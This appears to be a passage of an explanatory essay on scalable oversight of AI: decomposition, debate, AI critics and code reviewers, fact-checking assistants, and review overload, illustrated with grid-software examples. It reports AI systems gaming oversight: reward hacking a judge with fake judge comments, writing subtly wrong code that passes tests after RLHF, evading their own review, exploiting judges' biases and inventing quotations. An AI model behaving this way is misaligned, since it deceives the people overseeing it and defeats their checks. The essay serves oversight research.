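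Current models can read a whole novel at once, so these scores are out of date. But some of the faults came from splitting the text, and a better model would not necessarily avoid them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The model reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter shows that he wanted a dance. Wu and colleagues also describe how the final summary can omit a main theme of the book, such as slowly growing love or resentment, because each hint of it is too small to include in a chapter summary.

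### Checking AI's work in parts

More recent studies let an AI do the splitting. In one, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini divided a question into parts, answered them and gave its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the parts where its confidence was below 80% and could overrule it on the rest. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

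The researchers tried this on 191 questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 points on very hard exam questions and 10 points on factual questions that needed a search. It did not rise on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model split those conversations by subject, which would help people see the topics but not judge whether a speaker was lying. The gains come from only a few questions of each type, so their exact sizes are unreliable, but it makes sense that the method helped most where the parts were independent.

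Shi and colleagues tested a similar method on their much larger set of questions, using Google's Gemini to do the splitting. Accuracy, measured by majority vote among three raters, rose only from 62.5% to 64.5%. People did 11.5 points better than they had without help when Gemini's own answer was right, but their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when it was wrong. Their accuracy at recognising detailed unsafe plans for an AI agent also fell, from 89.7% to 84.9%.

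That is a bad result for oversight, where people are most needed when the AI is wrong. The study did not assign questions and raters in a way that proves the method caused the fall. If the method did cause it, the AI's suggested answers may have contributed more than the splitting. On one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had filled in 96% of the parts before people saw them, so they were mostly reviewing its work. The engineers could avoid this by having judges answer each part before they see the AI's answer.

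None of these tests involved a plan as long or as open-ended as a change to a regional grid. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses using splitting to supervise AI research whose quality is hard to judge, and finds it unclear whether such methods work for that research.

### What the parts can hide

A plan can be bad even if every judge is right about every part. Suppose a power line is rated for 100 megawatts and carries 80. The new software may shift up to 15 more megawatts onto the line in an emergency at each of two substations, one near each end. An engineer who reviews either substation alone finds a maximum load of 95 megawatts and correctly passes it. If both substations shift power at once, the load reaches 110 megawatts, which exceeds the line's rating.

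Dividing the limit itself works better than checking substations in groups, because 40 substations make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. If four substations can send power to the line, the engineers can allow each to add at most 5 megawatts. The total can then never exceed 80 + 4 × 5 = 100 megawatts, so judges can check each substation separately. However, this rules out software that would safely send 15 megawatts from one substation while the others send nothing. Making a strategy easier to split can therefore make it less competitive. There is no obvious way to divide some properties like this, such as whether the AI is being honest about the plan.

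Harm can also build up over steps that look harmless. The engineers might approve any stage of the installation that reduces the grid's spare capacity by no more than 2%. If each of 20 stages takes 2% of what remains, about a third of the spare capacity is gone by the end, though no judge has seen a large drop. It would be safer to compare the grid after each stage with the grid before the work began, and to limit the total reduction.

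Changes to the evidence are harder to spot. *What Did the Agent Actually Do? (2026)* notes that ordinary-looking decisions during a long AI task, such as changing the criterion for success or dropping incomplete records, can alter the result. For example, when the AI reports on the trial substations, it might leave out every hour with missing sensor readings. That is a normal way to clean data, but if the software tends to fail when a sensor cuts out, it also removes those failures from the report. A judge who sees only the cleaned data will find nothing wrong with it.

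Whoever chooses the parts can steer the conclusion. If the AI splits the installation into 40 questions, each asking whether the software will run safely at one substation, the correct answer to all 40 may be yes. But none of the questions covers the months when half the substations have the new software and half have the old. During that time, both systems may respond to the same overload. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents (2026)* raises the same problem in training AIs that delegate work to copies of themselves. Rewarding the copies for solving their sub-tasks doesn't show whether those were the right sub-tasks to create.

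Somebody therefore has to judge whether the answers together settle the question. Ought gave some of its judges this job, and they still missed the gap in the argument about the banned film. The engineers would be more likely to catch such a gap if they wrote their own list of questions before seeing the AI's, or if two teams split the plan independently and looked into every question that appeared on only one list. Wu and colleagues had a fixed program, rather than the AI, divide the books, but moving the cuts still changed the summaries considerably. A conclusion deserves more trust if it holds up under several different splits.

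The AI's answers can also influence which parts people check next. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting people follow their suspicions while reserving a fixed share of checks for items drawn at random from a complete list. If half the checks are random, each check is at least half as likely to find a fault as a purely random one, however the AI directs people's attention. This method can't find faults in anything missing from the list, such as a question that everybody forgot. It also works only if the fault shows up in a single item, and in some bad arguments nobody can say which step is wrong.

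### Building upwards

Once people have accepted a result, they can use it as a premise for a harder question without checking it again. Mathematics grows in this way. A formal proof can rest on a very long chain of earlier theorems, because a proof checker makes so few mistakes. (Mathematicians may later divide such a proof up to explain it, but the checker doesn't need them to.)

A structure that relies on human judgement can't have nearly as many levels. Suppose each answer depends on three answers from the level below, each judgement is 99% reliable, and any mistake makes the result wrong. The chance of a correct answer is 99% at the bottom level and 96% one level up, then 88%, 67% and 30% at the next three. Christiano and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their toy problems, where accuracy dropped slightly with each level because several lower answers had to be right.

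This calculation assumes that each answer has its own premises. In practice, many answers share a premise. Suppose the engineers accept the table of line limits in January, when they approve the trial at the first few substations. The trial goes well, and over the following months they approve 20 further steps that rely on the same table, including a plan to retire some backup generators. The limits were for winter, so all 20 steps turn out to be unsafe in July. Until then, the growing number of approvals makes the table look well tested, although nobody has checked it since January.

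So people should spend the most effort on the results that many others depend on. Work on book summaries offers some support for this. Wu and colleagues generally found that extra training on the lowest level also improved the summaries one level up. The engineers should also record which approvals depend on which results. Then, when someone notices that the table is wrong, they can suspend those 20 approvals and leave the rest in place. This would be much harder with iterated amplification, because the AI would have learned from answers based on the wrong table, leaving no separate premise to withdraw.

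## Two AIs arguing before a human judge

People who split a plan into parts must check every part or choose which ones to check. In a debate, a second AI makes much of this choice for them. It wins if the first AI's case fails, so it has a reason to look for the weakest point. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI on questions that people can't judge directly.

In the basic version, two AIs, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Irving and colleagues use the question of where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each AI picks the point it expects to defeat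 the other's last one, so the judge never hears about most of the differences between the two places and has to settle only the final disputed point, which is how fast she can get a passport.

The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as something to test. They also intended debate mainly for training, after which the AI could answer without an opponent. To meet the checkability requirement, the grid engineers would have to have the AIs debate the actual strategy being checked.

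### Finding one step in a million

Suppose the AI's blackout forecast comes from simulating a winter of about 116 days in ten-second steps, roughly a million in all. Alice reports the state of the grid at the end, and Bob thinks she is wrong. The judge can't repeat the whole simulation, but she can work out a single step.

Alice states what the grid looked like at the halfway point. If Bob accepts this, the mistake must be in the second half, and if he disputes it, there must be one in the first half. Alice then states what the grid looked like at the midpoint of the disputed half, and Bob again chooses a side. Since 2^20 is slightly more than a million, about 20 rounds narrow a million steps down to one. Alice and Bob agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it. The judge calculates the step and declares a winner.

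Bob has to know the right state at each midpoint, or he can't tell which half to dispute. Each step must also have only one right result, which is a problem for a forecast that involves chance. Irving and colleagues warn that Alice could choose the random events so that every step is plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely. If each week independently has a one in four chance of being mild, no single mild week looks suspicious, but 16 in a row would happen about once in 4 billion winters. Bob could answer with another plausible winter that ends badly, but he could do the same against a fair forecast. Fixing the random numbers in advance solves the problem in theory, though Irving and colleagues doubt that real AIs could learn to play that version well.

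### What a limited judge could decide

A judge works in polynomial time if the number of steps she needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a capped number of moves. A computer can answer it by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing the same memory, even though the number of lines is enormous.

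Irving and colleagues showed that for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom the right answer wins if both debaters play perfectly. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on question q after Alice says x and Bob replies y. Alice can be sure of winning if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = "yes".

Without Bob, the condition has only "there is an x", and the judge can settle only questions in NP. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, conditions of this form can express every problem in PSPACE.

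Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. It relies on several assumptions that people and real AIs break:

- The judge makes no mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that later formal work treats human judgements as the definition of what is correct, but a real person can carry out a check wrongly. She may also favour whatever she believed beforehand.
- The judge can check the last disputed point. Expert reasoning often depends on concepts or experience that nobody can reduce to steps a layperson can follow.
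- Both AIs always find the best reply, however much computing that takes.
- Training finds the best strategies and keeps them. Two AIs that had become honest might forget how to expose lies, and then one of them could profit by lying again.
- The AIs are evenly matched. Using two copies of one model achieves this, but the copies probably have the same blind spots.
- The AIs really compete. If one of them hacked the scoring so that both always won, Bob would have no reason to object to anything.

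### When neither side can find the mistake

The assumption about perfect replies caused problems as soon as researchers tried long debates between people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

The simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but finding those numbers is far harder. Suppose Alice claims that it has no factors. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which. If he picks a range at random and they keep dividing it, they will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, and Alice will win.

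The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, she sees a complicated argument that one AI defends and the other disputes, and every step she samples looks fine.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. They were more worried by their experiments with physics questions, where dishonest debaters could build obfuscated arguments for every question the team studied. To do this, a debater picks a related sub-claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater argues for it, then repeats the process. Soon the debater is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that almost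 anything follows from them. Honest arguments were no shorter, and two that the team had only partly written out already had more than 20 steps. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a final point to favour the honest side.

The researchers had fixed other tricks. To stop debaters from changing what an ambiguous statement meant, for example, they saved a copy of the debater when it made the statement. The opponent could question the copy later, and the copy had no information about which part of the argument was now in dispute. But they had no fix for obfuscated arguments. They concluded that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw, or if the conclusion would still hold despite a few flaws. If the case for the grid software has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

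### Two attempts at a repair

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debater with the right answer has the advantage even when its computing time is limited. But the debaters must write out the full argument in steps a person could judge, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. For a piece of software, a debater would have to document how and why every part works, rather than make a vague claim about 10,000 steps and split it up only when challenged. The judge still reads very little of the document, but the AIs have to produce all of it, and some of an AI's correct answers may have no written argument of manageable length.

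Prover-estimator debate keeps the argument short but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They split that sub-claim the same way and continue until they reach one a person can judge.

Suppose Alice's claim needs all ten of its sub-claims, exactly one is false, and neither AI knows which. Bob says that one of the ten is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. For simplicity, assume the judge immediately checks the sub-claim Alice chooses, and the payoff is the size of Bob's error. If Alice bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so she gains nothing on average. Bob has rejected the false conclusion without finding the mistake. If all ten sub-claims were true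 and Bob gave the same estimates, Alice would gain 0.1 every time.

With 1,000 sub-claims, however, Bob could deny the conclusion by doubting each one by only 0.1%, and an honest Alice would gain almost nothing by proving him wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ·ε of being wrong. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold has ρ = 1,000. Suppose instead that 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most of the studies support it. Bob can deny this only by saying that at least two of the eight are wrong, so he must doubt at least one of them by 25% or more. Here ρ is 4, and Alice can bet against a substantial doubt.

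To win, an honest Alice must also be able to correctly answer every sub-claim that might come up. Each split must be small, because Bob's work can grow exponentially with the number of sub-claims in it. And the human judge at the end must decide correctly.

An honest Bob can defeat a false claim even if Alice's argument is unstable or its sub-claims can't be answered. In those cases, the protocol rejects good arguments along with bad ones, which is the safer mistake but further reduces competitiveness. The guarantee against false claims applies to Alice's average reward over many questions, so Bob may still lose a particular debate. The first version of the proof was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision contains the new definition.

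The grid engineers should ask for arguments that still hold if one step is wrong. Several independent trials that support the same conclusion are better evidence than one long calculation in which every step has to be right.

### Judges in experiments

Many experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Researchers usually make the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time. This baseline is easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. Harder tests compare debate with a judge who answers alone, or who reads a separate case for each answer, where neither case responds to the other.

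The first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues, used images instead of language. A program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters chose them, one honest and one arguing for a wrong digit. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, which helped the honest one.

Results with language were less consistent, according to the summary in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't improve judges' answers to questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had better results when debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when there was no hidden text, judges who saw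 a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered without one. The grid engineers are mostly in this last position, because they can open the same records as the AI but may not understand them as well.

Later studies with human judges are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after reading a debate or talking to a consultant. For another study, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person judged only one debate, and about half started with a false general belief about the topic. AI models also served as judges.

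| Study | Judges | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | People | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| | Small groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
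| | GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| | Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Single human judges gained 16 points, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing and were still wrong about four times in ten afterwards. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance. The finding that people improved after reading a debate but not after talking to a consultant is better supported, and the COVID-19 study found the same.

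Voting improved accuracy, but accuracy hardly changed when Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate after reading it. People who were more confident after a debate were also more often right, so the engineers might send a case to more judges whenever the first ones are unsure.

Results for the AI judges were inconsistent. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the fall for Gemma, a small open model, was too large for that. Carro and colleagues report a possible explanation: *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge who is already right 85% of the time may gain little from debate and could become less accurate.

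### Debaters who exploit the judge

How a debater argues can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or heavy emphasis on early information. This shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The other side's speeches stayed the same, so that side couldn't point out the tricks. The researchers also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge. The result therefore shows that people are vulnerable to these tricks, but not how much a trained debater would gain against an opponent who could respond.

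Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Some of this gap may come from the stories themselves, because there were only four and each had a fixed speaking order. Even so, having half the judges read a debate in the opposite order would be sensible. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may just have been better judges, but asking for the evidence behind each claim takes little effort.

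AIs can learn such tricks during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on maths problems with a smaller model as the judge. When the model was trained without an opponent, its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. It learned to insert text that looked like the judge's comments, and about 30% of the way through training it did this in roughly 90% of its answers.

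The researchers then had the same model play a second role, earning reward for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without an opponent, and stayed near its peak instead of falling. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because nobody can tell when to stop training without correct answers to compare against.

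This worked only because the researchers limited the length of the objections. In early trials without a limit, the opponent wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. With limits of up to 150 words, the game stayed balanced, but a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain. When the researchers weakened the judge, the opponent invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. Letting the first player reply partly offset this. The opponent also learned to object whether or not it had been told to confirm correct solutions. A human judge should therefore expect Bob to attack a sound forecast as well as a bad one.

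### A debate about the blackout forecast

Suppose Alice forecasts that the new grid software will reduce blackouts by 30% next winter. Bob objects that she dropped every hour of trial data that had a missing sensor reading. Alice replies that this made no difference. Bob names an evening in January when a sensor failed at one substation and the power went off two minutes later. Alice says that a tree had fallen on a line nearby. An engineer finds a record of the fallen tree in the repair crew's log and declares Alice the winner.

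The engineer has checked only that a tree caused one blackout. Everything else she believes about the forecast depends on Bob. He could have attacked the weather data, the demand figures or the plan for the repair crews, but he chose to dispute the cause of that blackout. If he is good at finding mistakes and wanted to win, his failure is evidence that the forecast is sound. She still couldn't explain why the software should prevent blackouts.

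How much she has learned depends on how often Bob exposes a bad forecast. With the same proportions as for the checking tool earlier, 10% of forecasts are wrong and 95% of sound ones survive. If Bob exposes 80% of the wrong ones, about 2% of surviving forecasts are wrong. If the wrong forecasts come with obfuscated arguments and he exposes only 10% of them, the share is 9.5%, barely better than the 10% she started with. The debate she reads could be identical in both cases.

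If the log had shown no tree, the data cleaning would have removed a failure that mattered, and she would have had a good reason to reject the forecast. She would not have learned that blackouts will rise, because Alice's conclusion could still be right for some other reason.

The engineers can estimate Bob's success rate by planting mistakes in old forecasts and counting how many he exposes. They would have to plant simple mistakes, like a wrong number in a table, as well as ones spread thinly across a long argument. Even then, the test would cover only mistakes that people had thought of, and an AI trained to win debates may have found others.

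## AI assistants and critics that help people find errors

Most AI help that people use to check something is simpler than a debate. An AI lists possible errors, gathers evidence or gives a verdict with a confidence level, and a person makes the decision. An AI that points out possible errors in another AI's output is called a critic.

Critics are useful because an error is often easier to confirm than to find. To check that a list of 1,000 names is in alphabetical order, a person has to compare all 999 neighbouring pairs. If a critic claims that names 612 and 613 are the wrong way round, the person can confirm the error by comparing only those two, without having to trust the critic.

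This saves time only on errors that the critic reports. If it reports none, either the list is in order or the critic missed something, and she still needs 999 comparisons to find out which. Some errors also take a lot of work to confirm. If a critic flags the AI's forecast as too optimistic about how fast crews can repair a line in snow, the grid engineers may need days to decide whether the criticism is right.

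### Critics for summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary of a text. When people could see up to eight criticisms from a model, they found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

People who saw the model's criticisms might simply have accepted them. To test this, the researchers had some writers hide a flaw in a summary. People who saw the criticisms found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people who didn't. The writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both groups (71% and 73%), so the extra criticisms were not mostly mistakes.

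The study also found that a model could sometimes detect that an answer was flawed without being able to identify the flaw. This gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. An engineer who is told only that the grid software has a fault still has to find it herself.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. To test it on known errors, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than programmers from the same group did, although the programmers spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing each example.

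The researchers also let programmers start from CriticGPT's comments and delete, edit or add to them. These joint reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs. The programmers therefore contributed mostly by removing false alarms, and rarely added a problem that CriticGPT had missed.

In another test, CriticGPT checked answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person with access to the criticism substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. A second reviewer working without any criticism did so for 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not strictly comparable because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, but they suggest that it helped people find flaws they would have missed.

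Today's models are far more capable than those in either study. The tasks were also easier than checking a real system, because the programs were short and the researchers did not study bugs that spread across many lines.

### A reviewer for every change

By late 2025, OpenAI was running an AI reviewer on every proposed change to its internal code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that earlier AI reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the code around them. When the team gave GPT-5 access to all the code in the project and let it run programs, it caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms. This makes sense because a change that looks fine by itself can break something in a file it doesn't touch.

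The team wanted the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit was greater than the cost of reading the comment. If P is the chance that a comment is right, this means that

P · S − V − (1 − P) · F

should be positive. Here S is the cost that a correct comment saves, V is the cost of having a person check it, and F is the damage from a false alarm. Take a bug that would cost 40 hours of work later, a comment that takes one hour to check, and a false alarm that wastes two hours more. The comment is worth making if P is above 3/42, or about 7%. A spelling mistake that would cost half an hour isn't worth mentioning even if the reviewer is certain of it.

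Trębacz and colleagues accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers bypass a tool that wastes their time. But for the grid, the same formula implies that if missing a fault would be as bad as losing 10,000 hours, the engineers should check any comment with more than about a 0.03% chance of being right. At that threshold, they would check more than 3,000 false alarms for every real fault. A reviewer that suits a software company may therefore report far too few possible faults in a strategy that could black out a region.

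Even a correct comment can be hard to confirm. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that several times she thought the reviewer was wrong about her code and realized it was right only after an hour of close work. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade the comments also found it hard to judge code they didn't maintain. A busy person may well dismiss a correct warning because she doesn't have an hour to check it.

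The team names two main risks. One is that people will treat a clean review as a guarantee, which Trębacz said had already begun to happen. The other is that the model could learn to write code that gets past its own review, because the reviewer and Codex, OpenAI's code-writing system, are the same underlying model.

The team can't measure the second risk directly, so it looks at how often a comment leads the author to change the code. This happened for 46% of comments on changes written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on changes written by people. In a separate test with known bugs, the reviewer's performance also fell faster on AI-written code when it had less computing time. The team considers the reviewer about equally effective on both kinds of code. The differences could have other causes, but they are also consistent with a model being slightly worse at finding its own mistakes.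 Since the test with known bugs used only bugs that people had already confirmed, it can't show how many bugs both people and the reviewer missed.

### Combining people with an AI fact-checker

An assistant can also gather evidence and rate its own confidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested both kinds of help on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate, and careful raters had already established the right answers.

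The AI fact-checker split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave that verdict.

People working alone were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. The AI was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the people's majority vote. Using the people's votes for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

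The size of such a gain is easy to work out. If people take over a share s of the cases, and on those cases they are right with probability h and the AI with probability a, overall accuracy rises by

s · (h − a).

The gain here is 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 percentage points. It depends on the AI being able to identify which cases it is likely to get wrong. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the cut-off may work less well on new sentences.

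This is a sensible way to use scarce human time, but it doesn't meet the checkability requirement, because nobody looked at the other 1,638 sentences. The published percentages imply that the AI got about 125 of them wrong, which is more than half of all its mistakes. An AI that is consistently wrong about something will be confident about it, so people will never see those cases.

### What the assistant should show

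Jain and colleagues also tested which parts of the AI's work people should see. Groups given different amounts of help judged the sentences the AI was unsure about. The researchers then separated the sentences the AI had judged correctly from those it had judged incorrectly. This separation matters because assistance can raise average accuracy and still make people do worse when the AI is wrong, as Bridgers (2024) explains in *Scalable Oversight*, an earlier talk about the project.

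| What people saw | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| All of that, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Clearly worse than with no help |
| All of that, plus a confidence score | 84% | Clearly worse than with no help |
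| Two full cases, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

The reasoning and verdicts led to over-reliance, which means accepting a tool's verdict that one's own judgement, properly used, would have rejected. Showing people the AI's confidence scores did not prevent this, even though the scores were fairly accurate and were low for all of these sentences. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, probably because they still contained useful information even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The two opposing cases made little difference, but they were twice as long as any other version, and people may have stopped reading.

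When the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations and again combined their votes with the AI's verdicts, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, single raters without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. By then, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate overall. The grid engineers would therefore have to keep testing their assistant as they gain experience, because help that improves their accuracy at first could later reduce it.

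### When help misleads people

Work with earlier models had already shown the danger of convincing explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers check claims using either a language model's explanations or passages from a search engine. People relied too much on the explanations when they were wrong. The researchers concluded that explanations might not be a reliable replacement for reading the passages, especially when the stakes are high. The later results from Google DeepMind and from Shi and colleagues support this.

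Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can make errors harder to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after this training, without setting the model up to deceive anyone. On programming problems, the model learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

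Critics can go wrong in the same way, because developers also train them on human ratings. CriticGPT learned from programmers who ranked its comments, and a critic could get high rankings by sounding thorough. The inserted bugs gave the programmers a firmer basis for their rankings, because they knew of at least one bug that a good critic should find. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without the inserted bugs, the critics did much worse. Training with an opponent, which Kenton and colleagues tried, is another partial remedy.

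People also can't rely on their own sense of whether an AI is helping them. In four experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and people rated it as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory. A later correction undid the increase in belief. These AIs were trying to persuade people, which an honest assistant doesn't do, but the experiments show that feedback such as "this was helpful" is poor evidence that an assistant has made someone's judgement more accurate.

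### More work than people can review

A good critic makes each check faster, but AI also increases the number of things to check. If a tool halves the time people need to check each change while AI triples the number of changes, the share they can check falls by a third.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set engineers the goal, in June 2025, of doubling their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was proposing 44.3 code changes a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company produced 3.1 times as many changes in total but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled.

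The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals with no comment.

These percentages understate the shift because the total number of changes also grew, to 3.1 times its earlier level. As the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The researchers say the company handled the increase by "routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster".

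It is not clear that the code got worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes over the next two weeks. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss unnoticed faults and code that has become harder to maintain. Other companies may also see a smaller rise in output, because this one had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

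To meet the checkability requirement, the company would have had to hold back changes that nobody had time to check and miss its target. It relaxed the requirement instead, apparently without anyone deciding how much human checking it was willing to lose. He and colleagues recommend that companies set goals for review as well as output, decide beforehand which changes can go through without human review, and track the code that people no longer look at.

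Replacing human reviewers with AI also makes reviews somewhat less varied. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Most of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct (81.8%). But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper far more often than two people did (an overlap of 20.9%, compared with 3.4%). Three AI reviewers covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel discussed, but raised only about half of the panel's specific criticisms.

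After a trial of AI reviews at the AI conference AAAI-26, 53.9% of survey respondents found the reviews useful, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). Nearly half thought the AI had missed points that a person would probably have caught, and only 13.8% had changed their view of a paper because of it. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel is worthwhile, but the reviewers on an all-AI panel are likely to miss the same problems.

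### Assistants built for oversight

If human time limits how much can be checked, it would help to have computers do more of the work and give people short explanations they can trust. Some researchers propose building specialised oversight assistants for this. A general chatbot won't be better than people at oversight until AI is better than people at most things, which may be too late. A specialised assistant could surpass people at oversight sooner if developers had enough data to train it.

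The proposal again relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. Finding a request that makes an AI give dangerous advice may take a huge search, but another model can usually confirm that the advice is dangerous. Developers can therefore train an assistant over millions of attempts, rewarding it automatically for each confirmed discovery, without having a person judge every attempt.

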